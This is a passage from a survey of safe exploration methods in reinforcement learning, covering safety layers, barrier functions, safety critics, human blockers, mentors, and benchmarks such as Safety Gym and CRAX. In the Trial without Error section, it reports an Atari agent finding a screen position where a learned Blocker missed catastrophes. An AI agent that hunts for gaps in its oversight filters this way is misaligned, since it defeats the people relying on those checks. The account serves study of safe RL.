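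When there are several limits, the layer computes a multiplier for each and corrects only for the limit with the largest multiplier. This is exact if at most one limit requires a correction at a time. A robot in a corner between two shelves might need two corrections, and correcting for one shelf could push it towards the other. Dalal and colleagues suggest treating the distance to the nearer wall as a single quantity. They report no trouble with corners in their tests.

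To train the network for g, they ran 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task and fitted the predictions to the observed one-step changes. Varied data mattered more than an accurate fit. When they repeated one random action throughout each episode, the predictions became more accurate but the safety layer worked less well. Episodes ended when time ran out or the object crossed a boundary, so collecting the data could involve violations. They argue that in a real plant, a cautious controller would take over at a stricter limit, before any damage occurred.

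The safety layer was tested on four simulated tasks. In two of them, the agent kept a ball close to a moving target by setting the ball's velocity. In the other two, it steered a spaceship to a target between walls by firing thrusters. With the safety layer, the agent never crossed a boundary while learning, in ten runs of each task. For comparison, agents without the layer were penalised for coming near a boundary. Six widths were tried for the penalty zone, and all led to many violations. On the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the safety layer learned to reach the target, because the others kept crashing before they could find it.

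These results depend on a safety margin. The layer predicts only one step ahead, so it can't detect an unavoidable crash that is still two steps away. Dalal and colleagues therefore made it start correcting early, when the ball was still 0.1 from the edge of a region of width 1, or the spaceship 0.05 from a wall. In the aisle example, a one-step check would let the robot reach speed 2 with no free cells. Keeping one cell in reserve would prevent that crash, but a heavier robot that takes longer to stop would need a larger reserve.

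Control barrier functions, a tool from control engineering, gradually tighten the limit on actions as the system approaches danger. The designer chooses a function h(s) that is positive or zero in safe states and negative elsewhere, for instance the distance to the nearest person minus one metre. Every action must satisfy h(s_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − α)h(s_t), where α is greater than 0 and at most 1. With α = 0.2, a robot with 2 metres to spare may use at most 0.4 metres in the next step and 0.32 metres in the one after, so it slows down as it approaches and never crosses the limit. As with the safety layer, an optimiser looks for the smallest change to the action that meets the condition. The guarantee requires accurate predictions and, in every safe state, at least one action that meets the condition. In *CAPSULE*, Narava, Verma and colleagues (2026) trained a model to make these predictions from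 a million recorded transitions, added a margin for the model's uncertainty, and allowed small breaches when no action met the condition. On three simulated walking and running robots with a speed limit, their method had fewer violations than three CMDP methods, but still had some.

### Learning which actions are dangerous

Some hazards have no measurable quantity that rises before an accident. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) assumes only a yes-or-no signal of whether the agent has failed, for example whether a walking robot has fallen over. The agent uses these signals to learn a safety critic, Q_C(s, a), which estimates the probability that action a in state s will lead to failure.

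An ordinary estimate of risk could easily be too low for actions that the agent has rarely tried, and exploration mostly involves such actions. Bharadhwaj and colleagues therefore train the critic to overestimate risk. Besides fitting the critic to observed failures, their training rule raises Q_C for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the recorded data. For familiar actions, the two adjustments roughly cancel. For new actions that the policy would choose, only the upward adjustment applies, so their estimated risk is higher than the evidence alone would support.

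During operation, the agent draws an action from its policy and carries it out only if Q_C is at most ε. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times, and if no draw passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. The threshold depends on recent experience:

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − V),

where χ is the permitted probability of failure per episode and V is the failure rate in the latest batch of episodes. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and V = 0.01, an action passes only if its estimated risk is at most 0.0002. If V rises above χ, the threshold becomes negative, no probability can pass, and the agent always takes the least risky of its draws.

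Bharadhwaj and colleagues also limit how much the policy changes per update, as CPO does. Their bound on the failure probability has the same loose term for step size, but subtracts an amount that grows with the critic's overestimate. They tested the method in five simulated domains, where agents steered through mazes with traps, a robot arm pushed a block and a four-legged robot learned to walk. Failure rates were up to 50% lower than with earlier methods, and task rewards were similar or better.

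Halving the failures still left many. Even with χ = 0, the agents failed repeatedly early in training because the critic was still inaccurate. Bharadhwaj and colleagues accept that an agent that learns about failure only by failing has to fail a few times, although engineers can move those first failures into a simulator. Stricter values of χ led to fewer failures but slower learning.

### A person who blocks actions

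People can recognise many dangers that no written rule covers. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent play Atari games in slow motion and block every action that would have caused a catastrophe. After about four and a half hours, an image classifier called the Blocker, trained on the person's decisions, took over for the rest of the training. Each game had one defined catastrophe: the paddle entering a zone near the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, the player shooting its own barriers in *Space Invaders*, and the bird losing a life on the first level in *Road Runner*. In all three games, the agent could avoid the catastrophe by changing course at the last moment, so the person needed no skill at the game.

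In *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, the agent learned to play well without a single catastrophe. In *Road Runner*, the death rate fell by a factor of 50, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. The agent could score more points in that game by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level, so it had an incentive to find deaths that the Blocker would miss. With an early version of the Blocker, it found one after 16 million frames. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner, where the picture looked unlike anything in the Blocker's training data, and waited there for the coyote. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels and retrained the Blocker, the death rate fell by a factor of 20. Any learned filter may have this weakness, because an agent that gains from harmful actions will, in effect, search for the filter's mistakes.

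The *Pong* agent also never stopped needing the Blocker. Long after it had mastered the game, it still attempted a blocked action about once every hundred episodes. The attempts became rarer only when the researchers switched off learning, which suggests that the agent kept forgetting what it had learned about the danger. A comparison agent that received large penalties but could still enter the zone continued to cause catastrophes for the same reason.

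Saunders and colleagues estimate the labour cost as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time a person needs per observation, N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe among them. In *Pong*, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which comes to a little over four hours. But ρ grows as the agent improves. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, ρ was around 100,000, and collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days of watching around the clock. For a game in which the agent needs 100 million frames just to reach all the dangerous places, they estimate at least a year. One of their proposed remedies is to seek out catastrophes deliberately, which is also the purpose of failure search.

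*UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that most recent real-robot systems still need a human operator to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. Its own method gives these decisions to a second learning agent and keeps human takeover as a fallback. This reduces the work of intervening, but someone still has to be available to take over as long as the fallback is needed.

### Does filtering stop the agent from learning the best policy?

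In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved that a sufficiently good filter does not reduce an agent's performance in the long run. Many researchers have assumed that filters reduce performance, because an agent that can't try everything might miss the best policy. Könighofer and colleagues, for example, warn that a post-shield can slow exploration.

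Their definition of a good filter corresponds to the shield's winning region and list of allowed actions, but also covers continuous states. Let Ω* be the largest set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever with certainty. In each of these states, let A_safe(s) be the set of actions after which the agent is certain to remain in Ω*. A filter φ takes the state and the proposed action and returns the action that the robot carries out. The filter is perfect if

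- φ(s, a) is in A_safe(s) for every proposed action a, and
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already in A_safe(s).

In other words, the filter stops every unsafe action and never interferes with a safe one. By the theorem, an agent with such a filter stays in Ω* throughout training, whatever algorithm it uses. Any algorithm guaranteed to converge on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter in place. If the agent learns the best policy for the filtered environment, that policy combined with the filter gets as much reward as the best policy that never fails.

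The proof rests on a comparison of what the agent can achieve in each state. Without a filter, an agent that must never fail chooses from A_safe(s). With the filter, it may propose anything, but the filter turns every proposal into a member of A_safe(s), and every member is available because the filter leaves it alone. For any estimate V of the value of later states, therefore,

max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE[V(s′)] } = max over a in A_safe(s) of { r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] }.

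Here s′ is the state that follows the filtered action on the left, and the state that follows a on the right. The two problems have the same Bellman equation, so they have the same optimal value. In the aisle, with three free cells at speed 1, the filter might replace "speed up" with "hold speed". The agent then compares slowing down, holding speed and a duplicate of holding speed, and the duplicate doesn't change the best value it can get.

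The theorem applies only when every episode starts inside Ω*, the environment and rewards do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded. It also requires a perfect filter that stays the same throughout and remains in place after deployment. Learned filters rarely meet all these conditions. The threshold of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, for instance, changes with every batch of episodes. A filter that is safe but too strict also falls outside the theorem, because it removes some actions from A_safe(s), and the best policy may need one of them. The result covers only the policy the agent eventually reaches, not how long learning takes.

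Oh and colleagues tested the theorem in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with a simulated car. In one task the car drove past pillars to a goal, and in the other it circled as fast as possible inside a square wall. They compared two filters built on the same learned fallback policy. The first, an approximate filter, used a neural network's estimate of whether the situation was safe. The second simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car came to a stop without hitting anything. Since a stationary car stays safe in these tasks, passing this check proves the action is safe.

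The filter that simulated ahead had no violations in five runs of each task. The approximate filter had some, but fewer than CPO or an ordinary RL algorithm whose episodes ended at the first violation. With either filter, the final reward matched or exceeded that of both comparison methods. In the circling task, the filter that simulated ahead also sped up learning and raised the final reward. Oh and colleagues suggest that the agent wasted less time on attempts that would have ended at the wall. There was less to gain in the other task, where the car often had a clear path to the goal.

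The zero covers only the time the car spent learning its task. The fallback policy needed two million steps of its own training in the simulator, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 steps for the tasks. The filter could also look ahead using the same kind of simulation the car was driving in, so its predictions had none of the sim-to-real gap they would have on a real warehouse floor.

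## Can an agent explore safely without knowing in advance what is dangerous?

Engineers have to prepare shields and fallback policies before the robot starts work. A simple argument shows that an agent cannot learn about danger safely without them.

Imagine two warehouses that look identical to the robot. In each, a metal plate that the robot has never driven over lies across the aisle. In the first warehouse the plate is solid and leads to a faster route, but in the second it covers a lift shaft and will give way. The robot can't observe any difference until it drives onto the plate, so its policy is the same in both warehouses. A policy that avoids the fall in the second warehouse by never trying the plate also keeps the robot on the slower route forever in the first. Choosing at random doesn't solve this, because a robot with a 10% chance of ever trying the plate has the same chance of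 falling in the second warehouse and a 90% chance of missing the faster route in the first.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) conclude in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that the problem is hopeless for an agent that can learn only by trying, since any untried action "could lead to paradise or disaster". Doing nothing is not always safe either. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025), a simulated drone and a cart balancing a pole both fail if the agent does nothing. Safety from the first step therefore requires prior knowledge, meaning information from outside the agent's own trials. This knowledge has to rule out the second warehouse, or at least make it very unlikely.

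### Assuming that safety changes gradually

If the robot can brake safely from 1 metre per second, it can probably do so from 1.1. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses this kind of smoothness to enlarge a set of safe settings. The agent can measure a safety value f, which must not fall below a threshold h. The designers supply at least one setting x that they know to be safe, and a limit L on how fast f can change, called a Lipschitz constant. Another setting x′ is then certain to be safe if

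f(x) − L·|x − x′| ≥ h, or equivalently |x − x′| ≤ (f(x) − h)/L.

If the safety value at x is 2 above the threshold, every setting within a distance of 2 from x is guaranteed to be safe when L = 1, but the guarantee covers only settings within 0.5 when L = 4.

For the robot, x could be its speed and f the distance in metres between the robot and a shelf once it has stopped, with h = 0. Suppose L = 4 and the robot stops 2 metres short of the shelf from a speed of 1 metre per second. Speeds up to 1.5 are then safe. The robot tries 1.5 and stops 1.6 metres short, so speeds up to 1.9 are also safe. From 1.9 it stops 1.2 metres short, which extends the safe range to 2.2. The steps shrink with the margin, so the robot approaches the limit without crossing it. Because real measurements are noisy, SafeOpt uses a cautious lower estimate of f from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts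 values at untested points and gives the uncertainty of each prediction.

SafeOpt can pick any safe setting directly, but a robot has to travel from one state to another. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) therefore adds two conditions. The agent must be able to reach a new state through states it already considers safe, and it must be able to get back safely.

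In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) proved that a safe area cannot grow without some assumption of this kind. Once the agent has found the largest area that its current knowledge shows to be safe, it can enlarge that area only by learning more about what lies outside. But all its data come from inside, so it needs an assumption that connects the two.

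Their own method applies to environments without randomness. The designers provide a Lipschitz constant for the environment's behaviour and an uncertain model, which lists the possible next states for every state and action and must always include the true one. The algorithm then alternates between two steps:

1. Compute the feasible zone, which corresponds to a shield's winning region together with the actions allowed there, treating every listed outcome as possible.
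2. Explore the whole zone and delete the outcomes that the new data rule out. With a Lipschitz constant of 2, for example, two state-action pairs at a distance of 1 lead to next states at most 2 apart. Once the agent has observed the result of one pair, it can delete every outcome of the other that lies further away than that.

Yang and colleagues proved that the zone never shrinks and the model never becomes less precise. Once both stop changing, exploration has reached an equilibrium, and the agent cannot safely learn more without new assumptions. The zone at equilibrium may still leave out much of what is safe. In simulation, the algorithm caused no violations and found all of the true feasible zone for a simple moving mass and 96% of it for a unicycle, but only 52% for a pendulum.

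The outcome also depends heavily on the numbers the designers supply. For the moving mass, the true Lipschitz constant was 1.73. With an assumed value of 1.90, the algorithm still found the whole zone, but with 2.00 it stopped after finding about 1%. The algorithm begins with exact knowledge of how states within a certain radius of the starting point behave, and it did no better when the researchers halved that radius. Yang and colleagues recommend starting with an overestimate of the constant and lowering it until exploration succeeds, but never below the true value. An engineer who doesn't know the true value can't tell when to stop lowering it. Recorded data can help estimate it, though data from a smooth part of the floor may not reveal a sudden change elsewhere.

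### Keeping a way back

Prior knowledge can also concern which mistakes the agent is able to undo. Many exploration algorithms come with proofs that assume ergodicity, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is final. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that most physical systems would break before such an algorithm had explored much. They require instead that the agent can probably get home. An exploration policy π_o is δ-safe if there is a return policy π_r such that

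P(the agent returns home | it follows π_o until someone recalls it, then π_r) ≥ δ.

The recall comes at a random time, and the probability includes the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works.

The condition applies to whole policies because a single state or action may be neither safe nor unsafe in itself. Suppose each crossing of a worn ramp has a 10% chance of stranding the robot. With δ = 0.8, the robot may plan two crossings, which it has an 81% chance of completing, but not three, which lower the chance to 73%. The return policy must also rely only on what the agent knows. If either the lift or the ramp leads out of a basement, the other traps the robot, and the robot doesn't know which is which, then a way home exists but the robot has only an even chance of choosing it.

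Finding out whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore enforce a stricter condition that is efficient to check. They tested it on a simulated rover exploring 2 square kilometres of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater and never get out. The table gives the information the rover gained about the terrain, measured as the reduction in its height map's entropy.

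| Required probability of return | Information gained |
| --- | --- |
| No requirement | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

Without the reversibility requirement, the rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. The safe versions learned more, but they started with a satellite map of the terrain, accurate to about a quarter of a metre. A rover with no information about a slope cannot tell whether it will be able to climb back up, so requiring reversibility does not remove the need for prior knowledge.

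The main objection to the requirement is that it also forbids good irreversible actions. For example, a robot's task may be to hand a parcel to a courier, which it can't undo. Moldovan and Abbeel agree that requiring a guaranteed return is too restrictive, since almost any system has some small chance of breaking down. At δ = 1, the Mars rover could not explore at all. In a smaller test, an explorer with δ = 1 refused a step from which it had an 80% chance of returning, although it could have discovered much more on the other side. Lowering δ permits more such steps, but it does not separate good irreversible actions from bad ones.

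The ability to return doesn't make an action harmless either. A robot that runs over a picker's foot can still drive back to the dock. Turchetta and colleagues compared partial versions of their method on simulated Martian terrain and found that the agent needs to check both that a state is safe and that it can return. A rover that checked only safety soon reached a place it couldn't safely leave. One that checked only its way back treated every state as reachable, including the unsafe ones. The full method explored over 80% of the safely reachable area.

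### Asking a mentor

An agent can also learn what is dangerous from someone who already knows. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows how badly thorough exploration can end without such help. It studies agents that are asymptotically optimal. In the strong version of this property, the agent's expected future reward eventually approaches the best still achievable from its current situation, in every environment that a computer could simulate. This is a modest standard, since a robot that has fallen down a lift shaft still meets it if no policy could do better from there.

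They assume that the real environment offers no way to earn nearly maximal reward forever. In that case, such an agent will with probability 1 either destroy itself or lose every opportunity to do so, which for a capable agent would be a severe loss of abilities. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any behaviour that the agent has endless opportunities to try, and suppose it gives up after n attempts.
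2. There is another computable world that matches the real one for the first n attempts, but in which one more attempt brings maximal reward forever.
3. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so in the second it passes up this reward for good. It would then not be optimal in every computable world, which contradicts the assumption. The agent therefore never gives up on anything.
4. If each attempt has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, it survives n attempts with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero. With ε = 1%, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7%.

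This is the two-warehouse argument with a hidden paradise instead of a hidden shaft. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never find out. The theorem doesn't establish how soon disaster comes, and it applies only to agents that must do well in every computable world. An agent that considers paradise too unlikely to be worth the risk can stop exploring, which Cohen and colleagues think is reasonable.

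Their own agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. The more it expects to learn from the mentor's next actions, the more likely it is to hand over control. They proved that the probability of handing over falls to zero and that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor. In a simulated grid with traps that carried a permanent penalty, the mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee scored higher than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and handed over control in about 7% of steps. But the mentor protects Mentee only during exploration, so Mentee could still enter a trap at other times if it wrongly expected a reward there.

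Plaut and colleagues asked how much help an agent needs to avoid catastrophe over a long period, and found that in general it needs a great deal. Suppose an agent faces a million decisions, spread evenly over 10,000 types of situation, and knowing the right action in one type reveals nothing about the others. If it asks a perfect mentor 1,000 questions, it has to guess in at least nine types out of ten, and about half its guesses are wrong. Even if a wrong guess carries an average risk of catastrophe of only 1 in 40,000, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would be certain to avoid it. Plaut and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any agent that asks questions less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually.

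The prospects are much better under two further assumptions. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were cheap. The other is that advice carries over to similar situations:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

Here m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe there. This is another smoothness assumption, so the method needs both smoothness and a mentor. The algorithm usually follows a policy that agrees with the mentor's past answers. It asks the mentor at random now and then, and also whenever the current situation is too different from every situation in which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take. As the number of steps T grows, the agent becomes almost as likely as the mentor to avoid catastrophe, and the share of steps on which it asks approaches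 zero.

However, the guaranteed decline is slow. If two numbers describe each situation, the bound on the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question shrinks roughly as T^(−1/10), where T is the number of steps, so reducing it tenfold takes ten billion times as many steps. An actual agent may need fewer questions, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will soon be able to work without the mentor.

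That result concerns only avoiding catastrophe, and left open whether an agent could also learn to earn high reward when its actions have lasting effects. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, proved that it can. Their algorithm works with irreversible actions and infinitely many states, and nobody has to reset the agent. Both the number of questions the agent asks and its total shortfall in reward grow more slowly than T. The shortfall matters for safety too, because an irreparable accident would reduce the agent's reward at every later step.

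### Starting from a rough model

Engineers often have a model of the system that is roughly right. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, showed how an agent can start from such a model and stay within a CMDP's budget while it improves. Besides some technical conditions on noise and smoothness, they assume that

- the designers know a bound B on the model's error, and
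- at least one policy stays within the budget, with some margin, in every environment that this bound allows.

Before learning starts, the algorithm randomly varies its initial model to create many versions of the environment. In each episode it looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward that keeps the expected cost within a slightly reduced budget in all of these versions. Suppose the reduced budget is 25 unsafe steps per trip, and a policy would take 10, 15, 20 and 35 unsafe steps on four simulated floors with different grip. A planner with a single best-guess floor might predict 20 unsafe steps and accept the policy, but the sampling method rejects it because it exceeds the budget on the most slippery floor. The algorithm adjusts the sampled versions to fit new data, so policies that once looked too risky may become acceptable.

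The policy must also lead to situations where the model's predictions are uncertain enough for the agent to learn something. If the policy with the best predicted reward already does this, the agent doesn't have to explore further. When no safe policy is informative enough, learning stops.

Vignola and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every policy the agent uses keeps to the budget, and that learning ends after a finite number of episodes with a nearly optimal policy. But that policy is nearly optimal only among those the agent can reach from its initial safe policies through a continuous series of safe changes. If the best policy lies beyond a range of unsafe ones, the agent may never find it. The guarantee also limits only the average cost, as any CMDP budget does.

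The proof can require a very large number of samples. With four state variables, B = 3 and a 5% chance that no sample is close to the truth, part of the formula alone gives nearly 200 million. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice, but an agent that uses fewer loses the formal guarantee. In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, their method stayed within the budget throughout, while a version that planned only with the average model exceeded it. They also tested a neural-network version on a small remote-controlled race car that had to drive around tyres. The car drove better than its initial policy and stayed within its safety limit in all three runs, but its first model came from recorded drives. They say that the task would have been ill-posed without prior knowledge.

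### Where the prior comes from

If the agent cannot supply the prior knowledge itself, that knowledge has to come from human design, past data or failures elsewhere. Human design includes hand-built shields and Lipschitz constants that engineers derive from physics. A mentor supplies human knowledge during learning instead of beforehand.

Past data can come from other tasks in the same environment. In *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues (2019) look for actions that were much worse than the best available one in every task the agent has already learned. Driving into a wall is bad whatever the destination, so an agent with a new destination usually rejects that action without trying it again. The agent avoids repeating old mistakes, but it first had to make them, either for real or in simulation. The method also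 can't reveal a danger that never reduced the reward in the earlier tasks.

Those first failures can happen in an isolated copy without hurting anyone. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues train a safety policy in simulation until it can recover from many dangerous situations. The policy then takes over whenever the agent's exploration looks too risky. They compare the agent to a hiker, who can cross unknown terrain because balancing works in much the same way everywhere. Few failures remained in their simulated tests. SOOPER, another 2026 algorithm, also takes its prior from a simulator.

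Vignola and colleagues' method also accepts an initial model from a simulator, with B as a bound on how far the simulator differs from reality. But finding B requires measurements of the real system, which the robot can safely collect only where it already has reason to believe it is safe.

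## What do Safety Gym and later benchmarks show?

The designers of a new method usually choose their own test tasks, which makes results hard to compare. A benchmark gives every algorithm the same tasks and the same measures of success. For safe exploration, those measures have to cover all of training, because an agent can cause a lot of harm before it learns a safe policy.

### A robot on an island

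*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced nine grid worlds, each at most 10 by 10 cells, that illustrate eight safety problems. The agent moves one cell at a time, loses a point per step and typically gains 50 points for reaching a goal.

Only one of the nine worlds, island navigation, tests safe exploration. A robot has to cross an island to reach its goal, and if it enters the water, it breaks and the episode ends. At every step the robot receives its distance from the nearest water, which it should keep above zero even while learning.

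Leike and colleagues trained two standard RL agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. Neither algorithm had a way to use the distance signal, so both ignored it. The agents would have passed a safety test of their final policies alone, although training them with real robots would have destroyed more than 100.

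Leike and colleagues defend such simple worlds as a minimal check, because an algorithm that behaves unsafely on a small grid is unlikely to behave safely in a complex setting, where testing is much harder. They add that a test suite can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there is none.

### How Safety Gym works

Safety Gym replaced the grid with simulated physics. Ray and colleagues built three robots for it. Point moves on a flat plane and has one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two wheels that it drives independently. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, so it has to learn to walk before it can do anything else.

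There are also three tasks. In Goal, the robot travels to a series of target positions. In Button, it presses whichever of several buttons is lit. In Push, it moves a box to a series of targets. On the way, it may have to avoid five kinds of hazard:

- Danger zones, which are circles on the floor that the robot should not enter. They do not physically obstruct it.
- Vases, which are fragile objects that it should not touch or move.
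- Pillars, which are fixed obstacles.
- Gremlins, which are moving objects.
- Wrong buttons, which are the unlit buttons in the Button task.

Each combination of robot and task has three levels of difficulty. Level 0 has no constraints and is used for debugging. Levels 1 and 2 make up the 18 constrained environments, with more hazards at level 2. The simulator randomises the layout before every episode, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a route.

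The reward measures progress on the task. A separate cost is 1 for every step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. Safety Gym lets the user set the cost budget.

Ray and colleagues recommend three measures: the final policy's average return per episode, its average cost per episode, and the cost rate over the whole of training,

ρ_c = (total cost during training) / (total number of training steps).

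They give several reasons for using the cost rate, ρ_c. A lower rate means fewer unsafe events, and the rate can be compared between runs of different lengths. It also counts every unsafe step, not only those beyond the budget, since equal costs usually mean equal risk. It is also easy to relate to the budget. With 1,000-step episodes and a budget of 25, the average training episode stays within the budget if ρ_c is at most 25/1,000 = 0.025.

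They call the choice "potentially controversial" and acknowledge two weaknesses. A run whose cost swings between 0 and 50 can have the same rate as one with a steady cost of 25. A dangerous start also counts for less in a longer run. For example, an agent with 100 unsafe steps in each of its first 1,000 episodes and none in the next 9,000 averages 10 per episode.

### What the first comparison found

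Ray and colleagues compared five algorithms. PPO and TRPO are standard RL methods that ignore the cost. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add a self-adjusting penalty, and CPO recalculates its penalty at each update. Every episode lasted 1,000 steps, and the constrained methods had a cost budget of 25 per episode. The Point and Car robots trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three runs per environment, each from a different random seed.

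The table gives averages over the 18 environments relative to PPO. Violation is the amount by which a method's final cost exceeds the budget, divided by the same amount for PPO. With a budget of 25, if PPO ended with a cost of 125 and another method with 84.3, that method's violation would be 59.3/100 = 0.593.

| Algorithm | Final return | Violation | Cost rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
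| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

The Lagrangian methods nearly met the budget but lost two-thirds to three-quarters of the return. CPO kept most of the return but removed less than half of the excess cost. Ray and colleagues attribute the remaining excess to approximation errors in CPO's updates and infer that Safety Gym is harder than the tasks CPO's designers had tested it on. Ray and colleagues also left out the learned failure predictor that CPO's designers had used to add a margin of safety.

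The constrained methods failed on Doggo, the legged robot, although unconstrained PPO learned to walk and achieved high returns. Across Doggo's six environments, PPO-Lagrangian's return was 0.0 times PPO's and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.054 times, both with little violation. CPO's return was 0.552 times PPO's, but its violation was 1.065 times PPO's, so it exceeded the budget by more than PPO did. A low final cost therefore means little without the return, because a robot that has not learned to walk seldom reaches a hazard.

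### How many unsafe steps does a successful run contain?

A Point robot that averaged exactly its budget of 25 unsafe steps per episode would take 250,000 unsafe steps over its 10 million training steps (10,000 episodes). At the same rate, Doggo would take 2.5 million over its 100 million steps. Not every unsafe step is a separate accident, since one trip through a danger zone may take many steps. But even at 20 steps per trip, 250,000 unsafe steps amount to 12,500 trips.

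A warehouse robot that trained this way at ten steps a second would drive for about eleven and a half days. If its cost counted the steps within a metre of a person, it could spend nearly seven hours that close to someone and still stay within the benchmark's limit.

Part of the reason is the budget itself, since a Lagrangian penalty fades once the cost falls below 25 and the agent has no incentive to go lower. The other part is that these algorithms update the policy from the latest batch of experience, which was 30,000 steps for Point and Car, and then discard it. If the robot avoids every hazard for a whole batch, that batch contains no examples of danger, so the next update is based on reward alone. The neural networks retain something from earlier batches, but without new examples of danger, the policy can drift back towards the hazards until new violations restore the penalty. Ray and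 colleagues conclude that learners of this kind, which have neither a stored memory of past experience nor a model of the environment, "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them".

A smaller budget does not solve the problem. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) trained PPO-Lagrangian for 5 million steps with cost budgets of 25 and 2 per episode. On the Goal task with the Point robot at level 1, the smaller budget reduced the final cost from 19.7 to 13.5, still far above 2, and the return from 14.5 to 8.5. A budget of 2 allows a total cost of 10,000 over the 5,000 training episodes, but the reported cost rate of 0.0222 per step implies a total of about 111,000. At level 2, the smaller budget did not lower the final cost.

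### Safety-Gymnasium and the problem of implementation

In *Safety-Gymnasium*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt Safety Gym on supported software and added robots, camera-based tasks, tasks for several agents and tasks in which a robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit. They also published their own versions of 16 algorithms.

The speed-limit tasks proved much easier than navigation. Averaged over six of them, PPO-Lagrangian reduced PPO's cost by 98% and its reward by 45%. The navigation tasks have random layouts, and their results varied much more. Doggo remained difficult. On its Button task, none of the eight single-agent constrained methods earned more than 6% of PPO's reward. On its Goal task, CPO earned 30% of PPO's reward and kept its cost within the budget of 25.

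Ji and colleagues report cost as a multiple of the budget, whereas Ray and colleagues report the excess as a share of PPO's excess, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly. But Ji and colleagues also ran OpenAI's older code on four of their navigation tasks, with the same budget. This makes it possible to compare two versions of CPO:

| Task at level 1 | Final cost, OpenAI's code | Final cost, newer code |
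| --- | --- | --- |
| Car, Button | 3.65 times the budget | 1.75 times |
| Car, Goal | 2.49 times | 1.63 times |
| Point, Button | 3.01 times | 1.61 times |
| Point, Goal | 1.99 times | 1.10 times |

The newer version came closer to the budget on all four tasks, but it still exceeded the budget every time and earned less reward. The 2019 implementation may therefore explain some of CPO's poor results that year, but it does not explain all of them.

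### What much longer training reveals

In *CRAX*, a newer benchmark, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) run the whole simulation on a graphics processor, which makes large experiments practical. They reached about a million simulated steps per second on two tasks, where Safety-Gymnasium reached at most 20,000. They tested seven safe RL methods and ordinary PPO on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, training each method for 500 million steps with a budget of 25 and repeating every run with ten random seeds.

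A method wins one of the 24 combinations of task and level if it earns the highest reward among the methods whose final cost is below 25.

| Method | How it treats the cost | Wins | Combinations within budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Adjusts a penalty gradually | 2 | 96% |
| PPO-PID | Adjusts the penalty with a PID controller | 1 | 79% |
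| PPO-Sauté | Adds the remaining budget to the state | 1 | 25% |
| P3O | Raises the penalty after a breach | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | Limits the cost within a trust region | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and lowering cost | 3 | 58% |

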